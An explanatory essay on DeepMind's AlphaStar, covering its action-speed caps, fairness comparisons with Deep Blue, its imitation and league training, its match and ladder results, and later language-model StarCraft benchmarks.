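A footnote to DeepMind's October announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), explains that selecting units, choosing an ability and picking a target together count as one of the 22 actions, though the game's counter may record them as three. So 22 actions in five seconds, or 264 a minute, could appear on the counter as 792 APM. Moving the camera also uses up an action, although the counter ignores it.

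AlphaStar reacts at roughly human speed, but its delay varies because it sets in advance when it will next observe the game, on average after 370 milliseconds but sometimes after several seconds. If an event occurs at a random moment in a 370-millisecond gap, AlphaStar observes it 185 milliseconds later on average and acts after another 110, for a total of about 295 milliseconds. The average delay is longer in practice because unexpected events are more likely to fall in the long gaps.

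Vinyals and colleagues also published the actions per minute (APM) of AlphaStar and its human opponents, as the game counted them. Each side exceeded its "top" figures only 0.1 per cent of the time.

| Race | AlphaStar, average | Humans, average | AlphaStar, top | Humans, top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 200 | 260 | 554 | 789 |
| Protoss | 205 | 234 | 537 | 907 |
| Zerg | 259 | 317 | 823 | 1,663 |

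AlphaStar is slower on every measure, but this kind of comparison misled people in January. The highest human figure, 4,199 APM for a Zerg player, must come largely from holding down a key, which can produce more than 100 commands a second. The table therefore does not show whether AlphaStar was still faster in battle. Korzekwa's early look at ladder replays is more useful here, and it found that AlphaStar's peaks were at most 380 APM and did not occur in combat.

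The cap also affected how AlphaStar played. In a smaller experiment, with one map and only Protoss, Vinyals and colleagues trained versions under different caps. Lowering the cap a lot made the program weaker, but so did raising it. They suggest that a program with more actions spends its training perfecting its control of units instead of learning a variety of strategies. TLO noticed the same change, and told Rock Paper Shotgun that a machine with weaker mechanics may develop more intelligence. The experiment compared programs with one another, so it doesn't show that an uncapped AlphaStar would have done worse against people.

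### What the limits left out

The new AlphaStar still did not play through a screen, a mouse and a keyboard. It received information about the game as numbers, including some that a person has to remember or infer, such as how soon an enemy unit could fire again. It could select any set of its units anywhere on the map, whereas a human has to assign them to groups beforehand.

Blizzard, DeepMind's partner, described AlphaStar's camera limits as stricter than they were. Its *DeepMind Research on Ladder*, which invited players to take part, said that AlphaStar could move units only to places within its view. According to Vinyals and colleagues, the camera restricted only some actions, such as placing buildings, and AlphaStar could target places outside its view more accurately than a person can. Within its view, it was less accurate than a person. Vinyals, who led the project, estimated its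 precision at about half the width of a mid-sized unit.

TLO said the program was better than people in some ways and worse in others, and that overall it felt "very fair". He was well placed to judge because he had played both versions, but he was also an author of the study. Some players on the ladder thought its play looked inhuman. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that they watched replays of the suspected accounts and saw actions that would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, for a person.

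The ladder players' consent was also weaker than Kasparov's. He knew the time controls and agreed to them. The ladder players had agreed that they might meet AlphaStar, and Blizzard had told them that caps existed, but not what they were. Vinyals and colleagues write that there is "no universally accepted notion of fairness" in matches of this kind.

### Does a fair match need limits?

Nobody capped Deep Blue's calculating speed. Kasparov complained about much else in the match, but he did not ask IBM to slow the machine down. If that was fair, limiting AlphaStar to 22 actions in five seconds may seem odd. StarCraft tournaments don't slow down professionals who act faster than their opponents either.

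Deep Blue's speed only helped it choose among moves that Kasparov could also have played, but a StarCraft program with unlimited speed can make moves that its human opponent can't. Vinyals and colleagues argue that the designers built the game around human limits and that removing those limits changes the nature of the game. A unit that is balanced when a person controls it may be far too strong when a machine does. In the example of the four soldiers, both players may know exactly what to do, but only the machine can do it.

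A former grandmaster-level player challenged this distinction in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*. The commenter argues that people can click fast enough to control units individually if they know in advance where to click, but that in a real game, working out what to do slows them down. On this view, AlphaStar's inhuman moves come from fast thinking, as Deep Blue's did, and a person would lose to it for the same reason people lose to chess engines at speed chess.

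The argument is probably half right. Thinking does limit how fast people play, and a cap on actions doesn't slow the program's thinking. But the argument doesn't account for accuracy, since a person who knows where to click will still miss more often when hurrying. It also doesn't show that limits are pointless. A win at speed chess is evidence of skill at speed chess, whereas most people who watched AlphaStar wanted to know whether it understood StarCraft.

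Whether to limit the machine's speed depends on the purpose of the match. Limits are necessary for testing whether a machine can out-plan a professional, and they should be strict enough that nobody can credit its win to speed. They are unnecessary if the only question is who wins, provided that the human knows the conditions and agrees to play. An unlimited match would still be worth watching, and Song won one. McCarthy's proposed chess tournaments with limited computing power had the same purpose as AlphaStar's caps.

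### Machines that are too slow

Language models have the opposite problem. *Brood War Bench* (Swerdlow, September 2026) reported 171 games of Brood War between language models that gave orders as the game ran instead of writing a bot beforehand. None played above beginner level, and Swerdlow thought a beginner with one simple early attack would have beaten them all.

The ten leading systems gave between 8 and 26 orders a minute, about as many as a person with a week's practice. At 8 a minute, an average of 179 frames pass between orders. Each system played 18 games. The benchmark ran OpenAI's models at several settings for how much they reason before acting.

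| Model | Reasoning | Orders per minute | Wins in 18 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | low | 25.7 | 14 |
| Astra | medium | 17.2 | 16 |
| Astra | very high | 12.6 | 18 |
| 5.6 Sol | low | 18.1 | 12 |
| 5.6 Sol | medium | 10.1 | 13 |
| 5.6 Sol | very high | 8.0 | 11 |

Both models gave fewer orders when they reasoned more. Astra won more often when it reasoned for longer, while 5.6 Sol's results changed little. With 18 games each, gaps of one or two wins are not meaningful. Being twice as fast clearly helped Astra little at this level.

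Extremely slow models lost, though. Older models tended to treat Brood War as a turn-based game, and opponents destroyed them while they were still thinking. Codex, the program through which OpenAI's models played, often sent a single worker to harass the enemy base, and the opposing model would spend dozens of seconds considering how to respond. In one game, xAI's Grok 4.6 sent six batches of commands in 43 minutes and never built a soldier.

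A cap on APM would have made no difference to any of these games. A fair test of the models' planning would have to slow the game or pause it while they think, and it would then no longer be a real-time game. A model can also avoid the problem by writing a bot in advance, as in McPheeters's benchmark, because the bot can act in every frame without waiting for the model.

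## Did AlphaStar do in StarCraft II what Deep Blue had done in chess?

AlphaStar came much closer than any Brood War bot to repeating Deep Blue's result. It won its first ten games against two professionals, and a later version ranked above 99.8 per cent of players on a public ladder. But DeepMind never arranged a match against a reigning champion, so AlphaStar's result is easier to dispute than Deep Blue's 1997 victory.

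### Why DeepMind chose StarCraft II

Brood War already had competitions and a programming interface when DeepMind became interested in StarCraft. Oriol Vinyals, who led the project, had worked on the Brood War bot Overmind. Vinyals (2016) announced the choice of StarCraft II in *DeepMind and Blizzard to release StarCraft II as an AI research environment*, where he acknowledged the Brood War community's work and stressed that the new environment would have Blizzard's direct support.

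Blizzard built StarCraft II's interface itself, whereas BWAPI's programmers had to work out for themselves how Brood War stores its data. Blizzard also supplied a Linux version of StarCraft II without graphics, so that researchers could run many games at once. According to DeepMind, Blizzard committed to releasing hundreds of thousands of anonymised replays from its online ladder.

The other reason was that programs would play through an interface more like a person's. In *StarCraft II*, Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) contrast the Brood War tools, which let a program command every unit separately, with their own interface, which imitates a person's screen and clicks. The program's actions correspond to a human player's, so it can learn from human replays more easily. It also doesn't need thousands of actions a minute to control an army.

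These are reasons of convenience and fairness, and they don't show that StarCraft II is the harder game. It was still hard for machines to learn. In 2017 DeepMind's first learning programs could not win a single full game against the easiest built-in opponent, and one struggled to keep its workers mining.

### Learning from human games

Deep Blue searched billions of positions before each move, while AlphaStar doesn't search during a game. Its neural network receives a list of visible units and a coarse map, and assigns a probability to each possible action.

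AlphaStar has about 10^26 possible actions at each step, too many to compare one by one, so its network chooses in stages. It picks a type of action, then how long to wait before looking at the game again, then which units should act, and then their target. Each choice depends on the earlier ones.

Vinyals and colleagues first trained the network to imitate people by predicting what the player would do next in 971,000 replays from the top 22 per cent of players. They then trained it further on 16,000 games won by players with very high ratings. This raised its win rate against "Elite", the strongest built-in opponent that doesn't cheat, from 87 to 96 per cent when both sides played Protoss. Imitation alone produced a program better than 84 per cent of ladder players.

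The team also gave the network a summary of each player's strategy, including the first 20 buildings and units. This let one network learn many different ways to play.

The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which a program plays games and training strengthens the choices that lead to wins. AlphaStar received a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The Brood War bot LastOrder had needed a reward based on the game's score because it lost every game at first, but AlphaStar could already win some.

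Even so, AlphaStar could easily have settled into one style. If a program that fights well with ground units tries flying units, it will use them badly at first and lose, so it will go back to ground units before it learns what flying units can do. Vinyals and colleagues countered this by penalising the network for drifting too far from human play. They also sometimes rewarded it for following a strategy taken from a human game.

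AlphaStar needed human data. In a smaller experiment, with one map and only Protoss, the full method reached a rating of 1,540 on a scale where a program that does nothing scores 0. Without human data it reached only 149, well below the easiest built-in opponent at 418. AlphaGo Zero had learned Go without human games, but nothing comparable worked for AlphaStar.

### Why plain self-play goes round in circles

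Suppose a program learns rock, paper, scissors by playing against its latest version. Version 1 always plays rock. Version 2 learns to beat it with paper, version 3 beats paper with scissors, and version 4 beats scissors with rock. Each version always beats the one before it, which looks like steady improvement, but version 4 is identical to version 1 and loses to version 2.

One remedy, called fictitious self-play, is to train each new version against an equal mixture of all the earlier ones. Version 2 still plays paper. Version 3 then faces rock half the time and paper half the time:

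- Paper wins half of these games and draws the rest.
- Scissors wins half and loses half.
- Rock draws half and loses half.

Version 3 therefore plays paper again. If the program switches whenever two choices are equally good, the first ten versions play rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, scissors, rock, rock, rock and paper. That makes four rocks, three papers and three scissors. Any single version is still easy to beat, but the mix of all versions gets closer to a third of each choice, which no opponent can exploit.

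The bots in the AIIDE competitions showed that StarCraft has similar circles. Agents trained by plain self-play also tend to abandon strategies that are slow to learn, and then lose the ability to beat them. In the smaller experiment, plain self-play reached a rating of 1,519, close to the 1,540 reached by the mixed training that AlphaStar used. But its win rate against the past version that was hardest for it to beat averaged 46 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for the mixed training.

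### The league

DeepMind found that fictitious self-play was not enough either. One drawback is that a program wastes most of its games on old versions it can already beat. Vinyals and colleagues instead chose opponents according to how hard they were. In one version of their formula, each opponent's weight is

(1 − x)^p

where x is the program's win rate against that opponent and p sets how strongly the formula favours hard ones. If p is 2 and the program beats three old versions 90, 50 and 20 per cent of the time, the weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64. It then plays about 1 per cent of its games against the first, 28 per cent against the second and 71 per cent against the third.

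The programs trained in a "league", a growing collection of saved versions, and had different jobs:

- **Main agents**, one for each race, tried to beat everyone. They played 35 per cent of their games against the latest main agents and most of the rest against past versions, mainly the difficult ones.
- **Main exploiters**, also one for each race, trained against the main agents and looked for their weaknesses. Once one of them beat all three main agents in more than 70 per cent of games, or ran out of time, the league saved a copy and the exploiter started again from the imitation stage.
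- **League exploiters**, two for each race, looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat.

An exploiter can be useful without being a good all-round player. It might learn a rush that any prepared opponent would stop, and the main agent then has to learn to stop it. DeepMind compares exploiters to friends who help a player practise by exposing flaws. Joel Benjamin and the other grandmasters did a similar job for Deep Blue, but IBM's team had to fix each weakness by hand.

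In the smaller experiment, adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and also adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The full league ran for 44 days and produced almost 900 saved players. Among them, the researchers counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included an exploiter, but only around 200 made up entirely of main agents. So the main agents mostly improved instead of cycling through strategies that beat one another.

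### Playing without seeing the enemy

Unlike the search programs for poker and Fog of War chess, AlphaStar never calculates the probability that an enemy has a particular army. It relies on memory instead, using an LSTM, the same kind of component as in LastOrder. A building that a scout saw five minutes ago can still affect what AlphaStar does now. The network can also vary its choices at random, which the soldiers-and-workers game showed to be necessary.

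Training used information that AlphaStar doesn't have when it plays. Reinforcement learning compares each result with an estimate of how likely the program was to win. Suppose AlphaStar defends well against an army twice the size of its own, most of it hidden in the fog, and loses. An estimate based only on what AlphaStar saw might have given it a 50 per cent chance. The loss is then much worse than expected, and training discourages the good defence. An estimate that also uses the opponent's army might have given it 10 per cent, so the loss counts for much less.

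Vinyals and colleagues based their estimate on information from both sides of the game. In a test against a fixed set of opponents, a program trained this way won 82 per cent of its games, while one trained with an estimate based only on its own side's information won 22 per cent. AlphaStar uses the estimate only in training, so this isn't cheating.

### Ten wins and one loss

At Blizzard's convention on 3 November 2018, someone asked whether visitors could play the program that day, and Vinyals answered that it was still a bit early in the research. According to Korzekwa, AlphaStar beat TLO 5–0 on 12 December and MaNa 5–0 on 19 December. DeepMind kept the results secret until 24 January 2019, the day MaNa won his live game against AlphaStar. Stokel-Walker (2019), in *DeepMind AI thrashes human professionals at video game StarCraft II*, reports that more than 55,000 people watched the live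 stream.

If the two sides had been equally strong, AlphaStar would have had about a one in a thousand chance of winning all ten games. It was clearly better under the conditions of those games, but those conditions favored it. It had bursts of speed and a view of the whole map, and it played only Protoss against Protoss on a single map. TLO normally played Zerg. MaNa was a more serious opponent, since DeepMind placed him among the ten strongest Protoss players.

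The professionals also faced a different version of AlphaStar in each of the 11 games. Each version MaNa faced had played the equivalent of hundreds of years of StarCraft, while he had no chance to learn how any one of them played. Kasparov also had little to study before the 1997 match, but he faced the same machine for six games, apart from changes IBM made between games.

### Grandmaster on the ladder

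In the summer of 2019, the more tightly limited version of AlphaStar played all three races on the European server of Battle.net, Blizzard's online service. With each race it reached the level of Grandmaster, the highest of the ladder's seven leagues. Unlike the chess title, a player can lose this rank.

| Race | AlphaStar's rating | Games won (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 25 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 18 |
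| Zerg | 5,835 | 18 |

AlphaStar's ratings put it above 99.8 per cent of about 90,000 ranked players on the server. That is very strong, but up to 180 players there could still have ranked higher, and the best players in the world are in that group or on other servers.

To check their calculations, Vinyals and colleagues also calculated TLO's rating from his 200 most recent games and got 6,334, which was higher than AlphaStar's with any race. Under Blizzard's rating formula, AlphaStar would have had about a 46 per cent chance of beating TLO as Protoss, 31 per cent as Terran and 19 per cent as Zerg. These are only estimates from 30 games with each race, but they suggest that the restricted AlphaStar played at the level of a professional and not above it.

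Digital Trends (2019) mentions that visitors to Blizzard's convention that November could play AlphaStar. Forum users have shared a score for games there against Joona Sotala (Serral), the 2018 world champion, without citing a source. Even if the score is accurate, games at a convention stand would not amount to a formal match.

### The comparison with 1997

| | Deep Blue, 1997 | AlphaStar, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | AlphaStar, summer 2019 |
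|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Reigning world champion | Two professionals, one not playing his usual race | Whoever the ladder matched it with |
| Games | 6 | 10 secret, 1 live | 90 |
| Score for the machine | 3.5–2.5 | 10–0, then 0–1 | 61–29 |
| Conditions | Standard tournament time controls | One map, one race, loose speed limits | Four maps, three races, tighter speed limits |
| Public? | Yes, as it happened | Only the game it lost | Anonymous, with replays published later |

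The case that AlphaStar matched Deep Blue's achievement in 2019 rests mostly on its ladder results. Vinyals and colleagues describe it as the first program to reach the top league of a popular professional esport without the game being simplified. AlphaStar also played far more games than Deep Blue. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026), a paper on giving language models a memory of past StarCraft II games, goes further and calls AlphaStar's performance superhuman.

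"Superhuman" is too strong a word for AlphaStar if it means able to beat the best players reliably. David Churchill, who runs the AIIDE competition, told Nature that AlphaStar was not even close to the level of a world champion. Serral held the world title throughout DeepMind's tests, and AlphaStar never played an agreed match against him or any other reigning champion.

The ladder games also could not show how AlphaStar would do against someone who had time to study it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge this, since its opponents didn't know who they were playing. The researchers had to stop one round of tests early because the anonymity had broken down. Yet Kasparov beat Deep Blue in 1996 by studying it, and MaNa won his live game against AlphaStar by finding a weakness and attacking it repeatedly. After the ladder tests, MaNa said he could still spot some of AlphaStar's weaknesses.

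The closest parallel to AlphaStar in chess is probably the first machine win over a grandmaster at tournament speed, in 1988. A machine beat the world champion nine years later. The same step might have taken less time in StarCraft, but DeepMind considered its goal met and moved on, which IBM did only after beating the champion.

### Later programs and language models

Other teams have since used league training with far less computing power. SCC (2020) and ROA-Star (2023) both learned from human replays and then by playing in a league, and their developers tested them against professionals. ROA-Star gives its exploiters specific goals and adds a component that estimates the opponent's strategy. Neither has had as much public scrutiny as AlphaStar.

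More recent research has largely turned to language models, which read a written description of the game and answer with orders. The first widely used setup was TextStarCraft II, in which the model makes high-level decisions and ordinary code controls the units. *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* (2025) reports that most of the models tested could beat level 5 of the ten difficulty levels of StarCraft II's built-in opponent. Elite is level 7, and DeepMind put it at around the standard of a human player in the third-lowest league. So these models, now several generations old, were much weaker than AlphaStar was before it had played any games against itself.

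Later benchmarks give the models more to do. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) describes a text version of the full game with all three races, detailed control of units, and games between models. In *Orak* (2025), which covers many video games, seven language models play each other at StarCraft II, but the game pauses while they generate their moves. The pause makes it a fairer test of planning, but it no longer tests real-time play.

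Another approach is to leave the fast work to a trained network and change how it plays. *TacticCraft* (2025) adds tactical instructions to a network that plays the full game, and *Adaptive Command* (2025) uses a language model to adjust such a network during play. This arrangement seems sensible because language models are slow at giving orders themselves.

None of this has produced a new contest like AlphaStar's. *TextCraft* (2026) notes that research on language models in StarCraft II has focused on the built-in opponents and on specific tasks, although the TextStarCraft II study also included games against people. TextCraft is a new strategy game that keeps running while the models compute their moves. It is simpler than StarCraft II, which makes it practical to compare 18 models over hundreds of matches.

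### What the method would need in Brood War

AlphaStar's method doesn't depend on anything unique to StarCraft II, so it could in principle work in Brood War. It would also address two weaknesses of LastOrder, its hand-written unit control and its shortage of training opponents, because AlphaStar's network controls everything and the league supplies its opponents.

The main obstacle is probably the cost of computing. Each of the 12 programs training in AlphaStar's league used 32 of Google's specialised TPU chips for 44 days. The whole league's training would have taken a single chip about 46 years. Each program also played 16,000 games at once, or 192,000 across the league, compared with 500 for LastOrder. The University of Alberta and the hobbyists who write most Brood War bots don't have that kind of equipment.

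Another difficulty is that the public replay collections for Brood War are much smaller. AlphaStar's imitation stage used nearly a million StarCraft II replays that Blizzard had released in a standard form. A team that wanted a fair match would also have to build a more human-like interface than BWAPI, because commanding any number of units at once is an even bigger advantage in Brood War than in StarCraft II.

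A company with enough money could overcome these obstacles, but it would have less reason to try now that DeepMind has shown that the method works in a similar game. A Brood War version would mainly interest Brood War fans. Training has become cheaper since 2019, though, and SCC and ROA-Star needed only a fraction of AlphaStar's computing power, so a smaller team might now be able to attempt it.
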